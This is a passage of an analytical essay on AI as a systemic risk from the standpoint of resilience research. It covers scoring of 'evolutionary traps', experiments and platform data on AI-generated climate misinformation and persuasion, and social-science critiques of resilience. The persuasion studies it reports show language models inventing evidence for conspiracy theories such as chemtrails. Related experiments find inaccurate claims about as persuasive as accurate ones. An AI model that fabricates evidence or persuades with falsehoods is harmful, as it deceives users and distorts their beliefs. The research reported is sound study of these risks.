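Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment "a first step" and invite scrutiny. The lead author's research programme at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Global Economic Dynamics and the Biosphere, is equally modest, referring to "a first scoping effort" in *evolutionary traps for humanity*. Globaia's later account of the scores is less cautious and calls the result that traps mostly worsen one another "a hard finding".

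No independent group appears to have repeated the scoring. In 2026 Søgaard Jørgensen and five co-authors extended the framework, comparing the 14 traps with 23 capacities that help societies cope with change or bring it about. According to Globaia's summary, they found a relationship in 72 of the 322 possible pairs. Only one capacity, choosing collectively which innovations deserve serious investment, directly addressed technological autonomy.

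That count seems too low. The list also includes designing things on the assumption that they will fail, which would cover manual controls on a planter or the staged updates that CrowdStrike introduced after its outage. Both reduce the harm automation can do when it fails. The capacities come from papers from 2003 and 2014, mostly based on small and medium-sized cases, and nobody compiled them with AI in mind. Three authors again did the scoring, mainly from written descriptions of the traps and capacities, so the new study applies the 2023 categories without testing them.

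The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for testing expert judgement. Experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight. A phase rating is hard to test this way, because it is unclear what event would prove a rating of 2–3 wrong. A panel that included people who build and use farm software could instead estimate the probability that, in 2030, more than a quarter of EU dairy farms with milking robots will be unable to keep milking their herds for two days without them. A survey in 2030 would show which experts had judged well.

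## Experiments and platform data on AI and climate misinformation

Misinformation is on the list of Anthropocene traps and was among the risks in the 2021 discussion paper. It is easier to study by experiment than most of the Stockholm argument, because researchers can show one group a false claim and another group something harmless. Galaz returned to the subject soon after the release of ChatGPT, with co-authors who study the brain, online behaviour and social bots.

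### The forecast of 2023

In *AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation*, a brief for the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit, Galaz, Metzler and colleagues argued that three technologies could reinforce one another. Recommender systems favour whatever holds people's attention, and hostile posts about a rival group do that well. Social bots share such posts in bulk, so more people see them. Generative AI lowers the cost of writing them. A campaign that once needed many writers could produce thousands of differently worded messages, each suited to its audience, and avoid filters that look for repeated text. They feared that the resulting distrust and division would undermine the decades of global collective action that climate change requires.

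In the brief's chapter on generative AI (*A game changer for misinformation*), Galaz, Daume and Marklund asked GPT-3 for a tweet denying climate change in response to the Australian bushfires. Within seconds, it produced one that described such fires as "just a part of life here".

Evidence that AI can produce climate falsehoods supports only the first of four links in the argument. People also have to see the material, some of them have to change their minds, and that change has to affect policy or behavior.

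The brief's evidence on the later links is weaker than it looks. For example, Galaz and colleagues write that in a Facebook experiment on 61 million Americans during the 2010 elections, users who saw that close friends had voted were 2.08 per cent more likely to vote. In the original article by Robert Bond and colleagues, that figure is the increase in users who clicked a button saying they had voted. Public voting records showed an increase of only 0.39 per cent, about a fifth as large. The experiment also did not involve misinformation.

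### Counting bots

Much of the data on climate bots came from Twitter, now X, because it used to give researchers easy access to posts. Daume, Galaz and Bjersér studied tweets about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 and found that bots amplified messages both for and against climate action, especially emotional ones. The brief's introduction calls social bots "polarizing", but the bushfire study better fits a later chapter, which says that their impacts are contested.

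Thomas Marlow and colleagues examined tweets from around June 2017, when Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. About 9.5 per cent of the accounts looked like bots, and on most days these suspected bots sent about a quarter of the tweets about climate change.

The team identified bots with Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account looks. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer in 2020 on 4,134 accounts known to be human or automated. It mistook some people for bots and some bots for people, and its scores for the same accounts varied over three months. If a detector catches 90 per cent of bots, wrongly flags 5 per cent of people and flags 9.5 per cent of all accounts, then about 5.3 per cent of accounts are bots, and about half of the flagged accounts belong to people. A detector that wrongly flags 9.5 per cent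 of people would flag the same share of accounts in a discussion with no bots.

Galaz and colleagues warned that Botometer could become unavailable if Twitter restricted access to its data. Twitter did so in 2023, and Botometer now relies on data from before the change. The best-known counts of climate bots therefore cover the platform before generative AI was common.

A bot count doesn't measure the use of generative AI, because a bot may only repost other people's messages and a person may post an article that a chatbot wrote. Meta reported in December 2024 that during that year's major elections, AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. This company figure covers only the AI content that fact-checkers recognised, and it predates the video generators that became popular in 2025.

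Levantesi's *The ABCs of AI and Environmental Misinformation* describes a 2023 test in which Google's chatbot Bard, when prompted with 100 false narratives, produced misinformation on 78 of them, including all ten about the climate. In a separate test that year, GPT-4 promoted all 100 falsehoods researchers gave it. In March 2023 the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, campaigned against offshore wind with an AI-generated image of a dead whale and wind turbines.

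### How many people see it

Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to US voter records and found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 election. Sandra González-Bailón and Manlio De Domenico later found that bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts during political crises in France and Spain, but less than verified accounts, such as those of politicians and news outlets.

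A determined group of people can reach a large audience without many bots. In 2019 a scientific commission published a "planetary health diet" with less meat and dairy, and opponents attacked it under the hashtag #yes2meat. Galaz and colleagues report that the critics reached 26 million people on Twitter, compared with 25 million for scientists and other supporters. Most of the critics' accounts belonged to real people, and the critics had far fewer followers than the supporters. Twitter's amplification probably helped them.

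How many people see a post can matter more than whether it is false. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2024) combined experiments on vaccine messages with data on what Facebook users had seen. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines, such as one about a healthy doctor who died after vaccination, reached so many people that their total effect was about 46 times as large. A similar calculation for climate content would show whether AI-generated falsehoods do more damage than misleading headlines that people write.

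Research on AI and climate misinformation using experiments and platform data has barely begun. Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, screened 976 publications and kept 57. They concluded that AI has so far served mainly as an "assistive layer" that helps people write, translate and illustrate climate messages. They also found that most studies of how organisations communicate about the climate treat AI as a tool for producing or analysing messages, and far fewer examine how it affects the spread of misinformation.

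### Persuasion in both directions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects.

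One participant suspected that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, the "chemtrails" theory. The model invented evidence for it, and the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99 per cent. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, that confidence fell to 10 per cent. Few people changed their minds that much, but the average participant was also less convinced after the correction than at the start.

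Simple safeguards made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while those debunking one still lowered belief by 11 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Conversations that promoted a theory had little effect on these posts, but debunking improved them considerably. If that holds on real platforms, people may believe more AI-generated misinformation than they share.

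These were conspiracy theories of many kinds, and a climate campaign could run a freely downloadable model with its own instructions instead of using a model with safeguards. Still, the result shows that an AI's power to persuade doesn't automatically favour truth or falsehood.

The debunking half of the experiment builds on a 2024 study by Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which a conversation with AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth for at least two months. The effect does not seem to depend on special trust in AI, since *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a later study, found a reduction even when people thought they were talking to a human.

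### Conversations about the climate

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people for their main reservation about climate change. Fifteen per cent thought it had natural causes, 10 per cent felt overwhelmed and 8 per cent worried about the economic effects of climate policy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss their reservation with a language model, chat with it about something else, or read about the scientific consensus.

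The tailored conversation substantially weakened people's reservations, but the consensus message did not. Both had small effects on general attitudes to the climate, and the conversation did more than the message to increase willingness to make sacrifices and donations to a climate charity. The conversation also worked on Republicans, though less than on Democrats or independents. Between 35 and 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

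Hornsey and colleagues got weaker results in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, which reports two experiments with 949 and 333 participants. Short conversations with ChatGPT made sceptics slightly less confident in their views and slightly more willing to act. Support for climate policy rose modestly in the second experiment. The effect on scepticism was inconsistent, and extending the conversation from three rounds to six brought no further benefit. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* that the effect had disappeared after two weeks.

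The results may differ partly because the researchers recruited different kinds of people. Someone who accepts climate science but feels overwhelmed is probably easier to help than a committed sceptic. The studies also used different comparisons; Hornsey and colleagues compared the chatbot with a press release about climate science.

Remshard and colleagues compared a chatbot with a more realistic alternative, a web search. They recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change. Some used a chatbot with added climate data and instructions to personalise its advice, some used an ordinary chatbot, some searched the web, and some did nothing. Users of the specialised chatbot planned more high-impact actions than people who searched the web, by about 0.22 standard deviations, but were not significantly better at ranking those actions by impact. Support for climate policy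 was about 85 out of 100 in every group, which left little room for it to rise.

Knowledge and support can also change separately. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, 149 students talked to ChatGPT about climate change. Their support for climate action rose from 5.58 to 5.81, but their misconceptions did not change. The researchers compared the students' answers before and after the conversation, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice.

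AI can also help bring accurate material to people who usually avoid it. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon used AI to reword headlines so that sceptics expected to disagree less with the articles, without making the headlines less accurate. Sceptics then engaged more with climate science, and those who engaged more ended the study closer to the scientific consensus. A misinformation campaign could use the same method to make false articles more inviting.

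### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* in June 2026. The study compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a text conversation, and a control group chatted about a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

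The main results combine the ten proposals and give no separate figure for climate policy. The researchers also told the models to persuade by providing information, so the study tested persuasion in general. It is relevant to climate misinformation only because it shows how AI persuades and how long the effect lasts.

AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. The models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Full-speed models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for limited ones. Conditions with more claims produced larger shifts in opinion. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing them. The correlation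 between the share of false claims and the feeling that a partner had lied was only 0.05.

This gives the Stockholm forecast some support, since easily generated text can make AI more persuasive. But the effect comes from many claims made within one conversation, whereas Galaz and colleagues wrote mostly about large numbers of posts.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment with a £1 bonus, AI raised average donations to Save the Children by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

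If 2 per cent of a country's adults had such a conversation with a model that argued against a carbon tax, and it worked as well as in the experiment, average support would fall by about 0.26 points at first but would be only 0.04 points below its starting level some months later. A campaign would gain most by holding the conversations just before a close referendum. Even then, it would have to get people to talk to the model, whereas the study's participants were paid volunteers, whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Repeated conversations might produce a larger or more lasting change, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that for future research.

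### The case that the fears are overstated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in October 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, supply had never been the main limit on misinformation. The internet already contained more falsehoods than anyone could read, most people paid little attention to them, and those who wanted them could easily find them. They expected better fakes to add little, because people can already deceive others with ordinary editing software or by falsely captioning a real photograph. Personalised messages require data about each person and still have to reach them.

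In 2024 Ceren Budak and colleagues similarly argued that exposure to online misinformation in general is low on average and concentrated among a fringe who seek it out. On this view, a person who rejects climate policy for political reasons may share an AI-made image of a dead whale without having learned anything from it.

The Stockholm group partly agrees. Galaz and colleagues describe misinformation as largely a symptom of deeper problems, including polarisation and declining trust, and note that people don't believe every emotional post they see. In Levantesi's 2024 article, Galaz acknowledged that the evidence of AI misinformation affecting climate opinion was still only experimental. Asheley Landrum, a science communication researcher at Arizona State University, agreed that there was little evidence such misinformation would influence people.

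Galaz nevertheless thought that volume mattered, because a message that appears more often is more likely to be picked up by someone with a larger audience. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, including several climate communication researchers, also replied to the sceptics in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than the sceptics suggest. A low average effect can hide serious harm by a few people. If 200,000 people see a false claim that relief workers are stealing land, and one in 10,000 threatens a relief worker, there are 20 threats, even if the claim has no measurable effect on national opinion.

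Landrum's main worry is that people will dismiss genuine information once they know that convincing fakes exist. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made, and a resident could dismiss a genuine flood warning in the same way. Because this can happen without anyone believing a fake, an experiment on whether people accept false claims would miss it. Researchers would also have to test whether people reject true ones.

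The argument that demand for misinformation is limited has become harder to apply since 2023 because people now ask AI for information. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A mistake or bias in a popular model could reach people who would never look for climate denial. Accurate models can also reach a large audience this way, and most climate experiments so far have tested accurate models.

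People may become warier of AI models. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings about a model's political bias made participants rate it as less persuasive. This wariness would weaken a dishonest campaign, but also make it harder for an honest chatbot to change a sceptic's mind.

### Laws, disasters and climate conferences

The weakest evidence concerns Earth-system governance, the institutions and decisions through which societies manage their effects on the climate and the biosphere. In *The Overlooked Climate Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Amanta and Wilson (2025) describe dozens of ways AI could hinder climate action, including a cycle in which science denial and political inaction reinforce each other. They write that the dead-whale image turned people against climate action, but they don't report measuring anyone's opinion before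 or after they saw it.

Galaz and colleagues claim that conspiracy theories about wind farms are already holding back renewable energy. They cite a 2022 study by Kevin Winter and colleagues, which found that people who believed in conspiracies were more likely to oppose wind farms. The study covered 4,170 people in eight surveys and experiments, but it didn't examine AI, and it measured opinions, not how many turbines companies built.

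False beliefs can influence laws. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned the release of substances intended to change the weather, and the chemtrail theory featured in the debates. The theory has circulated since the 1990s, so to blame AI for such a law, a researcher would have to show that AI-made material reached legislators or their voters and changed enough votes to affect the outcome.

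Disasters provide clearer cases because people respond immediately. After Hurricane Helene struck the southeastern United States in 2024, rumours spread, mainly through ordinary posts and speeches, that the federal emergency agency FEMA was withholding aid and seizing land. Threats against its staff led the agency to pause some door-to-door work in North Carolina. An AI-generated image widely shared after the storm showed a crying girl in a boat with a puppy. A Republican official who had posted it wrote that it didn't matter where the picture came from.

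An AI image seems to have changed an emergency response in England in December 2025. After a small earthquake, people shared a picture online that appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half to inspect the bridge and found it intact. The hoax delayed 32 trains. It was unrelated to climate and did little harm, but the same could happen during a flood, when inspectors have many real reports to check.

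When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, AI-generated videos of invented damage and of sharks in a hotel pool spread widely, and a government minister urged people to use official sources. To find out whether the videos did harm, researchers would have to ask residents what they saw and when they decided to take shelter, then compare people who saw the videos with similar people who didn't.

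Landrum expected climate misinformation to increase around events such as summits. It had done so before generative AI was widespread, and Grist describes false claims before the 2023 UN climate conference that governments were seizing farmland to cause food shortages. Before the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, the campaign coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation reported that false claims about the event had more than tripled between July and September. It also highlighted an AI-made video of a reporter in a flooded Belém. People post more about a conference as it gets closer, so the share of posts that were false would be more informative than the increase in the number of false posts.

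The conference ended without a plan to move away from fossil fuels, although more than 80 countries wanted one. Major oil producers had opposed such commitments long before generative AI existed, so their resistance is little evidence that AI affected the outcome. Several governments, including Brazil, France and Germany, signed a declaration on protecting the integrity of climate information. The declaration shows that misinformation is now a concern in climate diplomacy, but not that it changed the negotiations. Researchers could test for such an effect at the next conference, which opens in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, by recording countries' positions beforehand and asking delegates why any of them changed.

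### The forecast three years later

Galaz and colleagues were right about several technical developments. They expected chatbots that could engage users in real time, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI this way. They expected trouble from synthetic video, which became easy for the public to make between 2023 and 2025. They also correctly predicted that researchers would lose access to platform data when they needed it most.

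The brief gives too little attention to AI as a way of correcting false beliefs. It mentions digital media as a tool for collaboration and says that good arguments can work, but it treats AI persuasion almost entirely as a danger. Later experiments found that AI can also debunk conspiracy theories and weaken doubts about climate change, although the effects on climate scepticism are sometimes small and short-lived. The claim that ChatGPT had "completely" changed the conditions for online misinformation was also premature, if Meta's figures for 2024 are a fair guide.

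The central forecast is harder to judge. Galaz and colleagues wrote that AI "may very well" cause a perfect storm and that it would be naive to expect no effect on climate action, but they did not say when this would happen or how large the effect would be, so almost any later outcome would fit the forecast.

A useful test would record every climate post that a random sample of users saw and every answer a chatbot gave them about the climate. Researchers could then estimate how much of this content was false, how much of the false content was made by AI, and whether people who saw more of it later changed how they voted or prepared for floods. Users could agree to share their chatbot histories, but platforms would have to cooperate in providing the posts. Since October 2025, EU rules have allowed approved researchers to request data from the largest platforms.

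## Criticisms of resilience thinking and how far they reach

The 2023 forecast about climate misinformation was loose enough to fit almost any outcome, and critics have made a similar complaint about the concept of resilience. Social scientists also object that the concept hides conflict and encourages people to live with harm that others cause. Most of these criticisms date from between 2007 and 2016 and concern conservation, disaster planning and development aid, so it isn't obvious which of them apply to AI. The question matters because resilience scholars now give advice well beyond ecology. In *Resilience Science Must-Knows*, Norström, Queiroz and colleagues (2025) list nine things they think every decision-maker should know about resilience.

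### Whose resilience?

Muriel Cote and Andrea Nightingale argued in *Progress in Human Geography* in 2012 that researchers had extended resilience to societies without thinking hard enough about values or whose knowledge counts. In their view, power and competing values are part of how a social-ecological system works, rather than outside forces that disturb it. For example, a government might sell all the rights to a fishery to three companies. If the stock recovers from bad years and the catch is steady, an ecologist might call the fishery resilient. The villagers who used to fish there would object that this judgment doesn't count their livelihoods among the functions worth keeping.

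Resilience scholars answered with a literature review, which the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) summarises. Thomas Hahn and Björn Nykvist, both of the Centre, read 183 papers from 2011 and 2012, when the strongest criticism was appearing, to see whether they described systems that adapt by themselves, without people who have intentions and strategies. A third of the papers treated adaptation as something people do on purpose, so resilience research does not always leave people out, though critics could still ask about the other two-thirds.

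In a larger set of 798 papers from 2001 to 2015, only 44 mentioned "power" in the title, abstract or keywords, while 198 mentioned "transform". Hahn and Nykvist wrote that attention to both subjects was increasing "at least in absolute terms", but the literature was growing too. A word search is also a crude test, because it could miss a study of landlords and tenants that never uses the word "power" and would count a paper that mentions statistical power.

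The criticism that analyses of AI from resilience and sustainability science ignore power is mostly wrong. In their 2021 discussion paper on machine intelligence, Galaz and colleagues warn that equipment makers could lock farmers into poor contracts and that migrant workers could lose their jobs to automation. They also report the criticism that bodies such as the World Bank promote digital farming to raise total food production while neglecting poverty and inequality. In 2025 Galaz told the Beijer Institute that sustainability scientists urgently need to engage critically with AI, including as an industry and a political force. Schön and colleagues go further in their German assessment, which begins with the concentration of power in a few companies.

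These analyses are more open to criticism over what counts as a good outcome. Galaz and colleagues warn of "undesirable regime shifts" without saying who finds them undesirable. Hahn and Nykvist concluded that researchers should avoid such words or tie them to named people or an explicit standard, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Calling a change undesirable is easy to justify when a lake fills with algae, because hardly anyone wants that. It is harder to justify when people's interests conflict. If automation turns a mixed farming landscape into large maize fields, a beekeeper loses, the landowner gains and people in the city may get cheaper food. It also matters who does the judging, whether that is an expert panel drawn almost entirely from one Stockholm centre or researchers whose report Google DeepMind helped pay for.

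### Ecological words for social things

A lake's shore makes it fairly easy to say what belongs to the system, but a farming region that buys fertiliser from abroad and gets its advice from a distant data centre has no such boundary. In *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) list six ideas in resilience theory that cause friction between natural and social scientists: the system boundary, the assumption that the world consists of systems at all, equilibria and thresholds, feedback, self-organisation, and function.

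The concept of function causes particular trouble. It is uncontroversial to say that a kidney's function is to clean the blood. In the mid-twentieth century, many sociologists explained institutions in the same way, by what they contributed to the stability of society as a whole. Later sociologists objected that this made inequality look necessary and left little room for conflict. When a resilience scholar asks whether a food system keeps its "essential functions", a sociologist may see a return to the older theory.

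Olsson and colleagues want social scientists to bring their own concepts to sustainability research, with several approaches used side by side rather than one theory for both nature and society. *Transformational responses to climate change*, for example, replaces social systems with "social fields", arenas where people compete for position. A researcher applying this approach to farm data would ask how seed companies, equipment makers and cooperatives fight over who controls the records, and might pay little attention to feedbacks.

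How far these criticisms apply to AI depends on the claim. The lake model requires an equilibrium and a threshold, and ecologists have good reasons to use both for lakes. The formula for a region's harvest requires only a correlation between farms. The vocabulary of resilience fits claims about public opinion much less well. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on people's policy views faded within months. Forgetting would produce the same pattern as a resilient system returning to equilibrium, and calling public opinion a domain of attraction adds nothing to the explanation that people forgot.

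Talk of systems can also obscure who is doing what. Galaz and colleagues conclude that AI is spreading through farming and forestry because of better technology and "increasing demands from society" to manage scarce resources. But parts of the same paper make clear that the demand comes from specific groups with their own motives. Farmers buy tractors to save labour, investors want a return, and equipment makers want data.

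Resilience research has changed since 2015. *Expanding the contribution of the social sciences to social-ecological resilience research* (Stone-Jovicich, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) introduced articles in *Ecology and Society*, one of the field's main journals, that covered power and human agency among other themes. *Towards a context-driven research* (Ossewaarde, Filatova and colleagues, 2021) found that social scientists' work on resilience to climate change was much more diverse than a few decades earlier. For AI, Olsson and colleagues' objection is best read as advice to use ecological terms for soil, water and fish, and to apply them to voters or markets only with good reason.

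### Learning to live with harm

*Genealogies of resilience* (Walker and Cooper, 2011) makes a harsher criticism by comparing Holling's 1973 article with the 1974 Nobel lecture of Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed government planning. Both men doubted that anyone could predict a complex system well enough to control it. Holling concluded that managers should keep their options open and design systems that can absorb surprises, while Hayek concluded that governments should interfere less with markets.

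Walker and Cooper argue that Holling's thought ended up close to Hayek's, though Holling never cited Hayek and they do not say that he borrowed from him. By the early 2000s Holling was using the same cycle of growth, accumulation, collapse and renewal to describe forests and capitalism. This suited neoliberalism, a political outlook that prefers markets and individual responsibility to public provision. Walker and Cooper think the fit explains why resilience spread so easily through governments, banks and aid agencies. They single out the Stockholm Resilience Centre as a link between the theorists and international development organisations.

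Walker and Cooper's examples are mostly policy documents. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security wrote that Americans must "accept a certain level of risk as a permanent condition". In a 2008 report, two UN agencies, the World Bank and the World Resources Institute hoped that poor villagers would become more resilient by expanding businesses based on local ecosystems. Walker and Cooper object that development has come to mean helping poor people survive the damage done by earlier economic policies, with no prospect of reaching rich countries' living standards.

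In 2013 the political scientist Jonathan Joseph reached a similar conclusion from policy statements, especially "Anglo-Saxon" ones. He argued that officials spoke about systems but in practice asked individuals to adapt. Joseph (2016), in *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, extended the argument to international interventions, where past failures are used to justify shifting responsibility onto the people being governed. McKeown and colleagues, in *A social theory of resilience*, add that resilience thinking does not explain why some people are vulnerable. Other scholars reject the link with neoliberalism, and Mavelli, in *Resilience beyond neoliberalism?*, describes the debate as polarised.

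Whether Holling's ideas resemble Hayek's has no bearing on whether fish stocks have thresholds. Walker and Cooper also give a good counterexample to their own argument. They acknowledge that after the financial crisis Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared banking to an ecosystem to argue for reforming how regulators handle risk, whereas Hayek had used complexity to argue against regulation. The same theory can evidently support opposite policies. Walker and Cooper further claim that resilience thinking absorbs every criticism made in its own terms. This is almost impossible to test, because resilience scholars look closed-minded if they ignore a critic and count as absorbing the criticism if they change their theory.

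Resilience scholars reply that they recommend more than adaptation. A system in a bad state may need transformation, and Hahn and Nykvist suggest defining the capacity for it as the ability to break out of an established path and justify a new one by "a fundamentally different narrative". This answers the accusation in theory, but it doesn't address Joseph's point, which was about what agencies do when they put "resilience" in the title of a programme.

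Who pays for an AI system's failures can determine whether users cope with them or the supplier removes the cause. Suppose 1,000 farms use one forecasting service, which sends out a faulty update in one year out of five, costing each farm €500. The expected loss is €100,000 a year. Each farm could buy a backup for €60 a year, or €60,000 in total, or the supplier could prevent the faults by spending €20,000 a year on testing. Either would protect the harvest, and testing would cost less, but the supplier has little reason to do it unless a contract or a law makes it pay for the farmers' losses.

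The Stockholm researchers do more than tell farmers to cope. In 2021, Galaz and colleagues asked for mandatory rules alongside self-regulation. But the legal and economic measures Galaz called for in 2025 targeted AI's environmental footprint and would not stop an equipment maker from locking in its customers. The 2021 paper's call for "polycentric and flexible responses", in which several authorities share the task, does not specify what any company must do. Walker and Cooper's criticism applies most clearly to remedies such as manual controls and emergency drills when farmers or hospitals must pay for them and the supplier changes nothing.

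### Too vague to be wrong?

People who wanted to keep the concept of resilience also criticized it as vague. Brand and Jax (2007), in *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, sorted definitions by how far they include value judgements. They found a tension between the descriptive concept that ecologists started with and a later, more "malleable" one. A malleable term helps an ecologist, a mayor and an engineer work on the same plan while each means something slightly different by it, but it is much less useful for finding out whether an irrigation program damaged a valley.

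Research on people's resilience has also had trouble with measurement. *A systematic review of individual, social, and societal resilience factors* (2024) covers studies of how people respond to crises. Factors that seemed to protect people in one study often made no difference in another, and many effects were small. None of the studies explicitly examined the mechanisms involved. The review doesn't cover ecosystems, but its findings are a reason for caution about measuring a society's resilience by adding up a list of indicators.

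Ecologists have long had a partial answer. In 2001 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues asked "resilience of what to what?" and applied the question to lakes and rangelands. Tamberg and colleagues' four questions for modellers are similar, and Davidson, Jacobson and colleagues (2016), in *Interrogating resilience*, proposed a typology to make the concept easier to apply. Researchers have methods for identifying thresholds and alternative stable states, at least in ecosystems, and *Resilience and Resource Management* (2015) describes how they do this through observation, experiments and mathematical models.

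Analyses of AI as a systemic risk rarely make claims about resilience that are specific enough to test. Galaz and colleagues write that automation could speed up the loss of resilience in farmland. They mention drought and new pests as possible shocks, but do not specify a landscape or say where its threshold might lie. If yields on automated farms stayed high for ten years, a supporter could say that the damage was still hidden, so no result would count against the claim as it stands. The claim could still be true, and researchers could restate it in a form they can check.

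### A claim that could turn out false

Take an AI tool that advises maize farmers on seed, sowing dates and fertiliser.

| What to specify | Loose claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | Agriculture | Rain-fed maize farms in one river basin |
| Disturbance | Shocks | A growing season with less than 60 per cent of normal rain |
| Function to keep | Not stated | The grain harvest |
| Measure | "Loss of resilience" | Share of the normal harvest lost, and seasons until the harvest is back within 5 per cent of normal |
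| Comparison without AI | None | Similar farms, chosen by lottery, that get the tool only after the study |

The testable claim is that farms with the tool lose a larger share of their harvest in such a drought, or take longer to recover, than farms without it. If they do no worse on either measure, the claim is wrong for that basin.

The choice of measure can determine whether a tool appears to raise or lower resilience. Suppose farms with the tool normally harvest 10 tonnes per hectare and get 7.0 in the drought, while the others normally harvest 9 and get 6.8. The tool's users lose 30 per cent and the others 24 per cent, so measured by percentage loss, the tool has lowered resilience. Yet its users still harvest more grain in the drought. A government worried about hunger would probably want every farm to have the tool, while a farmer who had borrowed money expecting a 10-tonne harvest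 might regret using it. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, and say whose interests it reflects.

They also need a drought. If one comes every ten years on average, a five-year study of a single basin has a 41 per cent chance of including one. If the study covers eight basins far enough apart for their weather to be unrelated, the chance that at least one has a drought rises to about 98 per cent.

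Unlike a claim about a bad harvest, however, a claim about a regime shift needs a threshold. In the model lake, with a phosphorus inflow of 0.05, a sudden pulse has to raise the phosphorus in the water by 0.45 to tip the lake into the murky state. At an inflow of 0.07, a pulse of 0.16 is enough. If shared farm software raised the inflow from 0.05 to 0.07, it would cut the lake's resilience to such pulses by nearly two-thirds. For a real lake, researchers could give only a range, but measurements could still show that the range was wrong.

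Resilience scholars themselves point out a drawback of this kind of precision. Resilience to one known disturbance is called "specified" resilience, and the anthology *Community Resilience to Climate Change* reports that groups who use the resilience approach tend to concentrate on it. In doing so they may leave themselves fewer options when something new happens. A maize tool could do well in the drought test and still leave every farm exposed to an unfamiliar pest. Researchers can add tests for a pest, a jump in fertiliser prices or a week without the internet, but they cannot test for every surprise. Evidence such as the number of crop varieties can support a statement about a region's general resilience, but researchers should still present that statement as a judgement.

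### Resilient and bad

At an inflow of 0.05, the model lake can also settle in a murky state, with phosphorus at about 1.31. Restoring clear water in one step would require removing about 0.73, while adding 0.45 is enough to turn a clear lake murky, so by this measure the murky state is more resilient than the clear one.

The same thing happens in societies. A company that holds most of a region's farm records may survive a better rival, a price rise and a scandal because any farmer who leaves loses years of data. An authoritarian state can also have redundancy and response diversity. If it tracks people with street cameras, phone locations and informers, a mask may hide a protester from the cameras but not from phone tracking. Galaz and colleagues note that even relatively small amounts of location data from phones and vehicles can reveal who someone is. AI that searched all these sources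 together could make such a state more resilient in this field's sense, meaning better able to absorb disturbance while keeping its essential functions.

Resilience scholars call part of this problem a "rigidity trap". In Holling's later work, the term describes a society that has become so tightly integrated that it cannot change, and Walker and Cooper report that the usual example is an authoritarian government with a large bureaucracy. But the term fits only regimes that fail to adapt. A government that quickly learned to counter each new form of protest would not be in a rigidity trap, and it would be more dangerous for that reason. *The need for general adaptive capacity* (2024), which analyses resilience with the theory of complex adaptive systems, explicitly leaves aside the question of whether resilience is good.

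Resilience is therefore a poor goal by itself. People first have to decide which functions to protect and for whom, and they may reasonably disagree. Sometimes the right aim is to make a system less resilient. When satellites and deep learning find fishing boats that do not appear in public tracking systems, illegal fishing becomes less resilient to enforcement, and few people would consider that a harm of AI. Similarly, a rule that let farmers take their records to a competitor would weaken the data company's hold on its market and help the farmers withstand a price rise.

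## Slow degradation or sudden catastrophe: comparison with AI safety and AI ethics research

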